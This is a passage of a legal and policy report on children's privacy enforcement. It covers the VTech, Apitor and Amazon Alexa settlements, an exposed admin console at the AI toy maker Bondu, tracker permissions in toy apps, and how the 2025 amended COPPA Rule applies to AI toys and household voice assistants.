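VTech made basic security mistakes. It left the test site connected to the live one, had no system for detecting intruders, did not watch for large amounts of data being copied, and had not tested its site against well-known attacks.

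VTech agreed to pay $650,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. It said the settlement addressed "long-resolved issues" (EdWeek Market Brief's *Provider of 'Connected Toys' VTech Settles Federal Privacy Complaint*). The Register's *VTech hack fallout* (2018) puts the penalty at about 22 cents per child. The COPPA charges concerned only Kid Connect, and the penalty was about a dollar per Kid Connect account.

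The more demanding terms are in the order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018). VTech had to set up a security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. It had to send the FTC the first assessment, and later ones only on request. It also had to choose suppliers that could protect children's data and bind them by contract to do so. A similar term would be useful for AI toys, whose makers may send a child's words to four or five other companies. The order did not require VTech to delete data it had already collected.

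VTech was foreign, but the FTC could take action against it fairly easily because it had an American subsidiary and its lawyers already held the settlement money when they signed. The FTC also worked with the Canadian privacy regulator and, according to the law firm WilmerHale, with Hong Kong's.

### Apitor: a tracker inside the app

A software development kit is ready-made code that one company offers for others to build into their apps. A toy maker, for example, can install a kit that sends phone notifications instead of writing the code itself. The kit runs as part of the app. On Android, users grant permissions to the whole app, so a kit inside it can generally access whatever the app can. It can also send the data it collects directly to the kit's developer, and the toy maker may never see that data.

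Apitor's robots are programmable building sets for ages 6 to 14, which American customers bought on Amazon. They do not hold conversations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), customers needed Apitor's free app to control the robot. On Android phones, the app required permission to use the phone's location before it would connect to the robot over Bluetooth.

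The app had an ordinary reason to ask for location permission. Older versions of Android required it for Bluetooth searches, because nearby devices can reveal where a phone is. But the app also contained JPush, a notification kit from the Chinese company Jiguang. Once the user agreed, the app began sending the phone's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. Jiguang's privacy policy allowed it to use location data for advertising and to share it with others. The government did not allege that Jiguang had done so, and it did not need to, because collecting the data without a parent's consent already broke the Rule.

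Apitor was liable for a software kit it had not written because COPPA holds a company responsible when it benefits from letting someone else collect children's information through its service. The government brought a single count, for failing to notify parents and get their consent. Apitor's privacy policy said the company was committed to complying with COPPA. The government used that statement as evidence that Apitor knew the rules, which the government has to show before a court can impose a civil penalty. It did not bring a separate deception charge over the statement, as it had over VTech's false promise.

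According to Law360's *Privacy Lessons From FTC Settlement With Chinese Toymaker*, the FTC explained little of its reasoning and seems to have presumed that Jiguang was a third party. COPPA treats a supplier differently if it uses the data only to help run the service. A plain notification service might qualify for this exception, but Jiguang claimed much wider uses in its policy, which makes that hard to argue. The same question arises with an AI toy's model provider, which may use a child's words only to compose a reply or may also keep them to improve its products. The amended COPPA Rule gives parents more say over this kind of sharing.

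After the settlement, the FTC advised companies to find out how the software kits in their apps work and to read the privacy policies of the firms that supply them. Reading Jiguang's policy would have warned Apitor. But a supplier's policy can be vague or untrue, so a careful toy company would also record what data its app sends and where.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Apitor admitted nothing but accepted a permanent ban on collecting children's data without notice and consent. It must delete data when a parent asks and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. According to the FTC, Apitor must also ensure that any third-party software it uses complies with COPPA. The order gave Apitor 60 days to delete the personal information of everyone who had used the Android app, unless it had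 notified a parent and obtained consent. Within the same period, it had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. As worded, the deletion duty also covers users aged 13 and 14, whom the COPPA Rule does not protect.

However, Jiguang, which had received the location data, was not a defendant. The settlement does not oblige Jiguang to delete its copy unless a court finds that the company was acting together with Apitor and knew of the order.

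### Bondu: an open console

Bondu sells an AI toy dinosaur for children aged 3 to 9. The researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis wanted to know whether AI toys were safe for their own children, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *An AI Dinosaur Toy Exposed 50,000 Children's Private Conversations*. They found the company's admin console on the web and could log in with any Google account, so they did not have to break in. A Google login confirms that someone controls an account, but the website must still check whether that person is allowed in, and Bondu's console evidently did not.

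They could see children's names and birth dates, details of their families, their likes and dislikes, their favourite snacks and the pet names they had given their toys. PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them* adds that the console also held the development "objectives" parents had set and written transcripts of all of each child's conversations with the toy. A stranger could use these details to start a conversation with the child.

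Bondu shut the console soon after the researchers reported it, and said it had found no evidence of misuse beyond their own access (HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*). The reliability of that finding depends on how good the company's records of past logins were. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) points out that Bondu's public account of its safety work, which described 18 months of beta testing, did not mention security or privacy. A filter may stop the toy from saying something frightening without protecting what the child tells it.

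Bondu would have limited the damage by keeping less data. Curio deletes transcripts after 90 days, whereas Bondu's console apparently held transcripts going back to the beginning. Parents who want to check on a toy need some record, but storing transcripts on the family's own phone would let them read the same conversations without putting those of every customer's child in one database.

Intelligibberish reported that a US senator wanted answers from Bondu. A senator can embarrass a company but cannot fine it or order it to delete anything. The FTC could seek a fine and deletion through the courts. VTech is a close precedent, because COPPA requires reasonable security whether or not a criminal exploits a weakness. As with Genesis, the agency would probably not reveal an investigation before it brought a case.

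### Trackers and permissions in other toy apps

Other toy apps request permissions similar to those Apitor's app requested. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* describes a June 2026 study in which the security publication Cybernews examined ten Android apps for children's AI and robotic toys, including Miko, Loona, Sphero and LEGO's SPIKE. Half of the permissions the apps declared were ones Android labels "dangerous", a category that covers access to private data or sensors.

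| What Cybernews found | Apps, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Requires precise location | 10 |
| Requests Bluetooth scanning | 8 |
| Contains at least one third-party tracker | 7 |
| Requests the microphone | 6 |
| Requests the camera | 5 |
| Contains advertising and profiling trackers | 2 |
| Contains a location tracker | 1 (Loona) |

These numbers show what the apps could do, not that they broke the law. Most of the trackers reported crashes or measured use, and COPPA allows some of that without consent. A talking robot needs a microphone, though not necessarily the one in the parent's phone. Several of the ten apps are for coding kits rather than toys that chat, and ten is a small sample. Still, all ten asked for the location permission that let Jiguang track Apitor's users. Since 2021, Android has let apps search for Bluetooth devices without that permission, provided they do not use the results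 to work out location, so on newer phones Bluetooth is a weak reason to ask for it.

The Mozilla Foundation (2025) also reported serious security holes in an audit of ten connected toys, including the talking robot Miko Mini. The University of Basel's *How smart toys spy on kids* found toy apps that demanded access to location or the microphone without needing it. One toy that used ChatGPT was sending out a stream of data that looked like audio.

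### What the two settlements punished

| | VTech, 2018 | Apitor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | Poor notice, no valid parental consent and weak security under COPPA; a false promise of encryption | No notice or parental consent under COPPA |
| Penalty | $650,000, due within seven days | $500,000, suspended |
| Data already collected | No order to delete it | Delete within 60 days, unless a parent was notified and consented |
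| Check on the main duties | Independent assessment every two years for 20 years | Sworn statement from the company about consent and deletion |

VTech's settlement let the company keep the data it had collected, while Apitor's did not. Unlike the case against VTech, Apitor's included no charge about security, although a company that did not disclose a tracker in its own app may well have had other weaknesses.

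The government also did not challenge the design of the products. COPPA bans companies from making a child's participation depend on giving more personal information than is reasonably necessary. Apitor's app, which would not control a robot until the user switched on location, may have broken this rule, but the government did not charge Apitor under it. It also did not question whether a children's messaging app needed a home address. If VTech and Apitor had told parents everything and obtained proper consent, most of the charges would not have applied, leaving only those about VTech's security and its broken promise. Apitor could then have kept sending a nine-year-old's location to Jiguang with a parent's agreement, even if the child objected.

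Neither the VTech case nor the Apitor case dealt with what a toy said. VTech's Kid Connect carried messages between people, and Apitor's robots did not talk. Bondu's dinosaur did talk, but the researchers' discovery was about who could read the conversations. Common Sense Media, a charity with no power to punish anyone, tested what the toy said to children.

### Whether a suspended penalty deters

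Apitor pays nothing unless a court finds that it hid assets or misstated its finances in the documents it signed in June 2025, in which case it owes the suspended $500,000 penalty. Each unlawful collection counts as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty per violation in 2025 was $53,088, so ten violations could have cost more than $500,000. The government alleged that the app had collected the location of thousands of children.

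Another small toy maker could easily conclude that the risk is worth taking. The FTC has to notice the app first, and even then a company with little money can expect to pay nothing. Larger companies may not be much more worried, since the $650,000 VTech paid was trivial next to its annual revenue of about $2 billion. Amazon agreed to pay a more serious sum, $25 million, over Alexa in 2023, but few toy makers could pay anything close to that.

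The FTC can answer that the rest of the order binds Apitor whether it has money or not. A court can punish a breach as contempt. In any later civil case by the FTC, the court will take the facts in the complaint as true, so the agency would not have to prove the original violations. Apitor also had to disclose its finances and swear that the disclosures were accurate. Insisting on full payment might have achieved less, because a company that cannot pay has little reason to cooperate, and an American agency would struggle to collect a civil penalty in China.

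This is a good defence of the settlement as a way of dealing with Apitor, but a weaker defence of its effect on other companies. Most of the injunction repeats what COPPA already required. The deletion order took little from Apitor if the valuable data was on Jiguang's servers. The settlement also covers Apitor's successors, but the FTC would have to recognise one that opened under another name. The threat of contempt matters to a company that has staff or property in the United States, or that wants to keep selling there. It matters much less to a maker that sells a few thousand robots through an online shop and then closes.

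For such a seller, being barred from an online store may matter more than a court defeat. Amazon kept selling Cayla after other American retailers had stopped, but in December 2026 it began pulling many AI toys and introduced strict checks on new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). Sellers now need Amazon's approval to offer children's AI toys there. Amazon can enforce this rule against a company in Shenzhen without a court or a treaty.

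But Amazon acted after some toys gave sexually explicit answers and unsafe advice in tests, according to *Sex, drugs, and knives* (Arntz, 2026). A toy that speaks politely while its app sends a child's location abroad would pass such a test, so the approval process would also have to examine the app and its software kits. Apitor's robots might not count as AI toys, because they do not converse.

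## Amazon Alexa: children's voice recordings kept without limit

In 2023 the US government accused Amazon, which now decides what AI toys its customers can buy, of breaking children's privacy law with its voice assistant, Alexa. It said Amazon kept what children said to Alexa with no time limit, and kept some of it even after parents had asked for its deletion. Unlike VTech, Amazon had not lost data to a hacker.

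These allegations never went to trial. The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued in a federal court in Washington state on 31 May 2023 and filed an agreed settlement the same day. A judge approved it on 19 July. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, but publicly denied breaking the law. The detailed account of its conduct therefore comes only from the government, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). According to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023), the case followed a 2019 complaint by advocacy groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay.

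### What Amazon kept

In May 2018, Amazon brought Alexa to children with the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a speaker costing about $70, and FreeTime on Alexa, a free service that let parents control what their children could access. To use them, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, and linked it to the parent's own. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles.

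When an Echo speaker detected its wake word, Alexa recorded the request and transcribed it. Amazon linked the recording and transcript to the child's profile and kept both indefinitely unless somebody deleted them. It also saved anything a child told Alexa to remember. A child who started using Alexa at four and asked ten questions a day would have left about 29,000 recordings by age twelve.

Until September 2019, a parent who wanted to delete recordings had to find the right page on Amazon's website or contact customer service. That month, two months after the FTC first formally demanded information, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but it did not change the default. The government alleged that Amazon still held the personal information of thousands of children who had stopped using their profiles, some of them years before.

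### Deletion that left the words behind

Amazon told parents that they could view, hear and delete recordings at any time. But until mid-2019, deleting a recording removed only the audio. Amazon kept the transcript in other databases and could still use it to improve Alexa. Parents could not notice this, because the play button and the text both disappeared from the app.

The COPPA Rule covers voice recordings, as well as information about a child that a company collects from the child and combines with an identifier, such as a customer number. The government relied on this wider category for transcripts of children's questions, which contain no voice, because Amazon stored them with a code that led back to the child's profile. If Amazon had removed every such link, the transcripts might have fallen outside the Rule.

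Amazon also let 30,000 employees access Alexa users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, though about half of them had no business need for it. Many did not work on Alexa products. Such wide access broke Amazon's own rules, but the government did not allege that any of these employees had listened to a particular child's recordings.

Amazon separately failed to delete some location data, which affected adults as well as children. The Alexa app asked for the phone's location for purposes such as giving the local weather, and Amazon told users they could delete this data. But it also kept copies in secondary databases that deletion requests did not reach. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as corrected that October, learned in April 2019 that it was not, and took action in September 2019. Further errors came to light on five occasions up to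 early 2022. At the time of the complaint, Amazon had still not told the users affected.

Two of the government's four charges were for deceiving users about deletion, one concerning location data and the other voice recordings. A third was for unfair privacy practices, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Parents could hardly avoid the harm when the app hid the transcripts from them. In a later post on AI, the FTC said it weighs harm to consumers as well as the technology's potential benefits, and that Amazon had failed this test.

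The last charge, under COPPA, was that Amazon kept children's recordings too long, kept transcripts after parents asked for deletion, and gave parents an untrue notice about deletion. Unlike Apitor, Amazon did ask parents for permission, but consent to record a child does not allow a company to keep the recording forever.

### How long is "reasonably necessary"?

Under the COPPA Rule, a company may keep a child's information only for as long as reasonably necessary to fulfil the purpose for which it collected the information. To apply this limit, a regulator has to identify the purpose and determine how long it takes to achieve. Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings indefinitely, and the government rejected all of them in one short paragraph of the complaint.

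Amazon said that it needed the recordings to respond to children. The government answered that responding takes a few seconds, which is hard to dispute. Amazon's current *Children's Privacy Disclosure* supports the government's point. It says that without a parent's permission, Amazon may process a child's voice to provide certain services but will not store the recording. In a longer conversation, the assistant has to remember what the child said earlier for more than a few seconds, but it can do this with text, which it needs to keep only until the conversation ends.

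Amazon also wanted parents to be able to review what their children had said. The government accepted that parents may want this but denied that it requires storing recordings forever, though it did not say how long would be enough. Tessa Gorman, then the acting US Attorney for the district, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that some parents might be delighted to keep the recordings for sentimental reasons, but that this should be the parent's choice and not Amazon's. If so, the main fault was keeping recordings forever by default. Amazon could reply that parents who left the setting alone had also chosen, but that reply is weak if they did not know about the setting.

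Neither side raised the child's interests. Under Amazon's default, a mother could play back what her daughter had asked a speaker at age five when the daughter was twelve. The mother could delete the recordings, but COPPA gives the daughter no right to ask Amazon to delete them.

Amazon's best argument was that it needed the recordings to improve speech recognition. The government itself said that children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults, so software trained mostly on adults will probably misunderstand children more often. But this shows only that Amazon needs some recordings of children, not that it needs to keep all of them indefinitely, since hundreds of thousands of children were using Alexa and constantly producing new ones.

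Amazon's engineers might still want old recordings, for example to train a replacement system from scratch or to check that a new version performs at least as well as the last. I think the sensible solution is to keep a sample for a fixed period, but the complaint did not discuss this.

The test is also easier to apply to a purpose that ends, such as answering a question, than to product improvement, which never does. A company that lists improvement among its purposes can always claim to need the data a little longer. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (2023) quotes a statement in which three FTC commissioners rejected this reasoning, writing that a company's wish to improve its algorithms does not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely. Because Amazon settled, no judge had to decide whether they were right or how many months of storage would be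 reasonable.

### What the order changed

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, required Amazon to pay $25 million within seven days. That is about $31 for each child profile, compared with about a dollar per Kid Connect account in the VTech case. But Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, so it took in $25 million roughly every 35 minutes.

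| What the government alleged | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default | Delete the personal information in child profiles unused for 18 months; no time limit for profiles in use |
| Amazon kept transcripts after parents deleted recordings | Delete a child's personal information when a parent asks, and do not use it afterwards to build or improve models |
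| 30,000 employees could reach voice recordings | Make no false statements about access; no limit on how many employees may have it |
| Amazon kept location data after users deleted it | Delete it on request, and run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years |

The rule on inactive profiles is the only one that makes Amazon delete a child's recordings without a request. Amazon must find these profiles and delete the information within 90 days, unless the parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. The notice attached to the order gives parents 30 days to object. The rule still covers a child who turns 13 during the 18 months of inactivity. But the order left in place most of the default that the government had called unlawful, because a profile used even once a year never becomes inactive, and Amazon may keep all of that child's recordings until a parent acts.

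The 20-year programme requires Amazon to review at least once a year which employees need access to location data, and to train staff in handling deletion requests. No similar requirements apply to voice recordings, although the complaint's most striking figure was about access to them.

Amazon had to explain publicly why it collects voice and location data and how users and parents can delete it. It also had to post a notice of the settlement for six months in its Alexa FAQs and on the home page of its dashboard for parents. A vice-president must certify every year for ten years that Amazon is complying.

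Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims. It said it had obtained verifiable parental consent and had shared its approach with the FTC before launching Alexa for children. It defended keeping recordings until parents deleted them, saying this gave parents insight into their children's use and helped improve the service. A spokesperson called the new rule on inactive profiles a "small modification" to its practices, according to VentureBeat's *FTC fines Amazon $25M for violating children's privacy with Alexa*. This is a fair description of the rule on storage, but Amazon did not address the transcripts it had allegedly kept after deletion, or the 30,000 employees. Talking to the FTC before the launch would be a defence only if Amazon had disclosed these practices, and it did not say that it had.

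### Training on children's voices

Training a speech recognition system means adjusting the numbers inside it until it turns recordings into the right words. The trained system works without the recordings, so deleting them does not undo what it has learned. Removing the effect of one child's recordings would usually mean training the system again without them.

Under the order, once Amazon has deleted a child's information, it may not use that information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models and anything inferred from the data. But it may keep using any data product it built before processing the deletion. If a six-year-old's recordings help train a model in March and her father deletes them in April, Amazon must leave them out of later training but can keep the March model indefinitely.

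The same applies to the transcripts that Amazon allegedly kept against parents' wishes. If Amazon trained a model on them before deleting them, it could keep the model. The FTC announced that the order would bar Amazon from using such data to train its algorithms, but the order bars only future training.

The government obtained stricter terms in other cases. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. According to Fortune, that order required the destruction of algorithms, as had earlier orders against companies such as Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The Alexa terms may have been more lenient because parents had agreed to let Alexa record their children, so Amazon had collected the recordings lawfully and only later kept them too long. This does not explain the leniency over the transcripts, which Amazon had no permission to keep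 after a parent asked for their deletion. A settlement also depends on what each side will accept, and retraining Alexa could have cost Amazon far more than $25 million.

Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, and "certainly not to train their algorithms". His statement covers only indefinite retention, so it leaves room for a company to train on children's voices for a limited time with a parent's general consent. The case did not decide whether training needs separate consent, or whether a company must discard a model trained on data it should have deleted. The settlement bound only Amazon, though other makers of talking devices could take it as a warning. The FTC has since amended the COPPA Rule to expressly forbid indefinite retention.

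The FTC advised other companies to include back-ups and separate databases when they delete a child's data, and to treat transcripts as being just as sensitive as the recordings. For an AI toy, deletion would also need to cover any copies held by the speech and language companies that process the child's words.

### Alexa+ and children in 2026

The order applies to Alexa and any comparable successor, so it covers Alexa+, the newer version that holds open-ended conversations. Amazon (2026) says that hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa experiences and talk to Alexa two to three times more than before. In October it released new children's versions of the Echo Dot. If children also talk more, Amazon will collect more recordings and transcripts from them under the same rules.

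Alexa+ has features made for children. In one, Alexa answers a child's question and then suggests new topics (Amazon's *About the New Explore with Alexa*). In another, children make up stories with Alexa, which narrates them (Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*). Both need either a child profile with a voice ID, which is a stored model of the child's voice, or a device that a parent has set to children's mode.

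Amazon still gives the same three reasons for keeping children's recordings that the government rejected in 2023 as grounds for keeping them indefinitely. In the May 2026 version of its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the company says it uses children's recordings and transcripts to answer children, to let parents review their children's requests, and to improve its services, including by training its machine learning models. Parents can still choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but if a family never opens the settings, Amazon probably still keeps the recordings without a time limit. Amazon last updated its children's disclosure on 22 April 2026, the deadline for complying with the amended COPPA Rule. In it, Amazon says it keeps children's information for as long as its purposes require, but does not specify a number of months.

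Parents can also choose not to save voice recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing each request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. In its 2023 reply to the settlement, Amazon said that customers could choose not to have recordings and transcripts saved at all. Either Amazon has weakened the option since then or its 2023 description overstated it.

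Amazon says it now deletes the transcripts too when a parent deletes a child's recordings, which corrects the fault described in the 2023 complaint. But an assistant with a memory produces many other records from the same conversation.

| What Amazon or others may hold | After a parent deletes the recordings and transcripts |
|---|---|
| Notes that someone asked Alexa to remember | May remain |
| Preferences that Alexa has picked up, reminders and records of its actions | May remain |
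| Requests passed to the makers of add-on apps, known as skills | Amazon's deletion does not reach them |
| Copies no longer linked to the account | May remain |
| Models trained on the conversations | Amazon may keep and use them |

Unlike in 2019, Amazon now tells parents this, though they have to read a long page of FAQs to find it. Parents can ask customer service to delete any personal information Amazon collected through its children's service, and under the order Amazon must comply. The request should cover remembered details about a child as well as recordings, as long as Amazon can still link them to the child. It does not affect models that Amazon has already trained.

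Alexa's memory, like a talking toy's, can reveal one sibling's secrets to another. Amazon warns that anyone who uses the family's devices may be able to access the notes in "Remember This", the feature that stores what people ask Alexa to remember.

When a family joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon admits that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. A light or other signal shows when the device is recording.

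Voice ID is supposed to solve part of the problem of sharing a speaker by letting the device treat a child differently from an adult. But Amazon says Alexa may not always recognise a child's voice, and does not apply parental controls when it fails to. Voice ID also depends on stored recordings. If a parent chooses to save none, Amazon deletes the family's voice IDs, and if the parent chooses automatic deletion, voice ID may stop working. So the parents who are most careful about recordings may lose the feature that identifies a child's voice. They can set the speaker to children's mode instead, but then adults also get the children's version until a parent turns the mode off.

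## The amended COPPA Rule, applied to a device that a whole household shares

The ban on keeping children's data indefinitely is one of several changes the FTC made to the COPPA Rule in 2025, its first revision since 2013. The commissioners approved the changes on 16 January, but four days later President Trump froze new regulations until his appointees had reviewed them, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children's Privacy Rule…Again* (2025). The FTC then approved the COPPA changes again and published them on 22 April, along with its reasons, in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). They took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The toy industry had lobbied for this long compliance period, according to The Toy Association's *FTC Finalizes Updates to COPPA* (2025).

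The amended Rule still works best when a company can connect one child to one parent, which is hard to do with a device a whole household shares.

### What the amendments require

The Rule already treated recordings of a child's voice as personal information. It now also covers biometric identifiers that software could use, alone or with human help, to recognise a person, such as voiceprints, faceprints and gait patterns. Industry groups wanted the definition to cover only identifiers that a company uses to recognise someone. The FTC refused, because companies could then collect voiceprints and keep them for later use. It also refused to exempt biometric data that a company deletes promptly, because thieves can steal data even during brief storage and a child cannot change her voice afterwards. A company must therefore get a parent's consent before its speaker learns to recognise a six-year-old's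 voice.

The FTC did concede one point to industry. It dropped its proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data" because the phrase might include data that could not identify anyone. kidSAFE, a certification programme for children's services, had asked whether the phrase covered the text of a child's chat with a connected toy. Such transcripts still count as personal information if they are linked to a child's account, as the government argued in the Amazon case.

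**Separate consent and AI training.** A parent must be able to agree to the collection of a child's data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. A company now needs a second, separate consent for disclosure unless it is integral to the service, which the FTC defines as necessary to provide what the customer asked for. Sending a child's question to a language model so that the bear can answer should pass this test. Disclosing data in return for payment, for advertising or to train AI does not, and the company may not withhold the toy from a parent who refuses.

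Trade groups warned that parents would tire of clicking through requests for consent to third-party disclosures. The FTC responded by letting companies ask either during sign-up or later, when a child reaches a feature that needs the disclosure, as long as the parent takes a distinct action to agree. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* says it remains unclear whether a company must ask again each time it adds or changes such a disclosure. The online privacy notice must give both the names and the categories of the third parties, although businesses objected that their suppliers change often.

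The second consent applies only when the data goes to another company. A toy maker that trains its own model on children's conversations needs just the general consent, because the FTC accepts improving a service as a purpose if the notice lists it. The FTC also interprets the Rule as banning the collection of more data than a child's activity reasonably needs, even with a parent's permission. But a toy has to hear a question to answer it, so training on the same words later involves no extra collection. A parent who objects to the toy maker's own training may have no option but to return the toy.

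**Retention.** Every company covered by the Rule must now publish a policy stating its purposes for collecting children's data, its business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. Companies asked for exceptions for fraud prevention, legal records, game scores and lifetime subscriptions. The FTC granted none, replying that a company can set a finite period for each, such as a fixed time after the child last uses the service. A company that makes a voice assistant could therefore keep recordings for years. If a child used the assistant every day from age four to twelve, the deletion period would not begin until the child stopped, although the company would still have to justify needing recordings from eight years earlier.

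The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked the FTC to accept "a general statement" of retention timeframes. The FTC declined, partly because the group had not explained what that phrase meant. Amazon's children's disclosure gives no number of months, which is hard to reconcile with the new requirement to publish a timeframe unless Amazon publishes one elsewhere. The privacy group EPIC wanted a tighter limit that would allow storage only for as long as necessary and proportionate to the service the child or parent requested. The FTC thought the existing limits were enough.

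**Security.** A company must have a written security programme, name an employee to run it, assess its risks every year and test its safeguards. Before it passes children's data to a supplier, it must take reasonable steps to check that the supplier can protect the data, and get written assurances. The Toy Association called the written assurances unduly burdensome, and the FTC replied that an email or the supplier's standard terms would do. kidSAFE warned that the costs could ruin small firms or lead them to "turn a blind-eye to children users". The FTC answered that kidSAFE had offered no evidence and that the duties depend on a company's size and the sensitivity of its data. Even a firm as small as Bondu would have to check for an admin console that anyone could enter.

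The FTC had also proposed requiring a parent's consent before companies could use certain data to encourage children to use a service. Children's advocates supported this as a limit on techniques that exploit young users. The American Civil Liberties Union and many businesses objected that it conflicted with the COPPA statute, and several raised free speech concerns. Others pointed out that it would also restrict homework reminders. The agency dropped the proposal as too broad, but said it could still pursue harmful techniques as unfair or deceptive practices. The Rule therefore does not stop a toy bear from urging a child to keep playing.

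### The exception for a spoken request

Under the COPPA Rule, a company collects a recording as soon as it receives it, even if it deletes the file a second later. Strictly applied, this would require verifiable parental consent before a four-year-old could ask a speaker for a song. After several companies raised the problem, the FTC announced in October 2017 that it would not take action over recordings kept so briefly. The *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017) explains that children who cannot write yet, and some disabled people, may need voice commands, and that a recording deleted at once is unlikely to help anyone contact a child.

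The 2025 amendments turned this promise into part of the Rule. The change matters because state attorneys general can enforce COPPA too, and a promise by the FTC did not bind them. A company may now record a child without a parent's consent if it:

- collects the child's voice and no other personal information
- uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request
- does not disclose the recording
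- deletes it immediately after responding
- explains all this in its online privacy notice.

In 2017 the FTC said that a device that asks a child to say her name falls outside the exception, because the name is itself personal information. It also said that the company may not use the recording to build a profile of the child or to identify her by her voice, even in the moment before deleting it. kidSAFE later asked the FTC to extend the exception to photographs, so that an app could turn a child's face into a cartoon and then delete the picture, but the FTC thought it had too little evidence to do so.

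A toy that remembers past conversations cannot use the exception. If a toy bear asks on Tuesday how Monday's swimming lesson went, the company has kept what the child said on Monday and used it for something other than answering Monday's request. Even if the company deleted the recording, the text it stored under the child's account counts. Memory is one of the main differences between AI toys and older voice assistants, so many of these toys will need a parent's consent before the child first speaks to them.

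A toy bear that deletes each conversation when the child puts it down is a closer case. To hold a coherent conversation, it must keep the text of earlier exchanges, whereas the FTC's examples are searches and commands, which don't require this. A Wi-Fi toy also usually sends a device identifier along with the audio. The Rule has separate exceptions for audio and for device identifiers, but each applies only if the company collects no other personal information. On a strict reading, a toy that sends both qualifies for neither exception. The FTC is very unlikely to have intended this, since it wrote its 2017 policy with internet-connected devices in mind.

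### When a company must treat the speaker as a child

The Rule classifies services by audience. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC weighs its subject, characters, music, language and advertising, along with evidence about its actual and intended audience. The 2025 text adds examples of this evidence, such as marketing plans, customer reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. Companies objected that reviews are unreliable and that rivals could fake them, and the FTC answered that it would consider all the circumstances and might give a review little weight.

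A teddy bear would probably count as directed to children on its looks alone, even if its maker gives no age range, as is the case with Kumma. According to FTC staff guidance, a company can't avoid the rule by banning children in its terms of service. If children are the main audience, the company must treat every user as a child.

A "mixed audience" service is directed to children, but children are not its main audience. A home robot sold to the whole family might qualify. If it does, its maker may ask each user's age before collecting personal information and apply the Rule only to those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, so the device cannot suggest an age or encourage a child to lie.

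Age questions work better on a screen with one user than on a robot in a living room. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Federal Trade Commission Updates to the COPPA FAQs* describes guidance that companies should stop children from going back to enter a different age, for example by using cookies. But a cookie identifies the device, not the person using it. If a grandmother answers first, the robot may treat the next speaker, aged seven, as an adult. The definition applies to "any visitor", so the robot should presumably ask each new speaker, but it would first have to detect that the speaker had changed. Some commenters wanted companies to verify the answers, but the FTC said it had too little evidence about the benefits and burdens of doing so.

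General-audience services have duties only if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting data from a child under 13, and they do not have to ask anyone's age. A company has this knowledge when a parent sets up a child profile with a birth date or writes to say that the user is nine. A high-pitched voice on a recording is probably not enough, because the test is what the company knows, not what it should have guessed. If a child tells an assistant that she is in first grade and the language model replies with a joke about first grade, the system has used the fact but no employee has read it. The Rule does not settle whether the company then has actual knowledge.

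The difference is large when the same five-year-old says the same sentence to two products.

| | Plush bear with a memory, sold for young children | General-purpose assistant on a kitchen speaker, with no child profile |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company find out the speaker's age? | No, it must treat everyone as a child | No |
| Consent before storing her words | Verifiable consent from a parent | None under COPPA |
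| Giving her words to another company to train AI | Separate consent from a parent | No parental consent under COPPA |
| Time limit on storage | Yes, in a published policy | None under COPPA |
| Parent's right to see and delete | Yes | None under COPPA |

A household assistant's exemption from the COPPA Rule ends once its maker learns that a user is a child, so the maker has a legal reason to avoid finding out who is speaking. If part of a general service is directed to children, everyone who uses that part must get the protections owed to a child. A storytelling mode for children on an adult's speaker could count as such a part.

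Congress wrote the knowledge standard into the statute, so the FTC could not replace it on its own. The standard can also be defended on privacy grounds, because a company that had to identify every child would have to examine every adult too. Regulators can still use it against a company that has plenty of evidence that its users are children. In 2024 the government sued TikTok, alleging that it knowingly let children under 13 open ordinary accounts. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. But in September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve what appears to be the same settlement, which would have cancelled an earlier order against the company (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026)).

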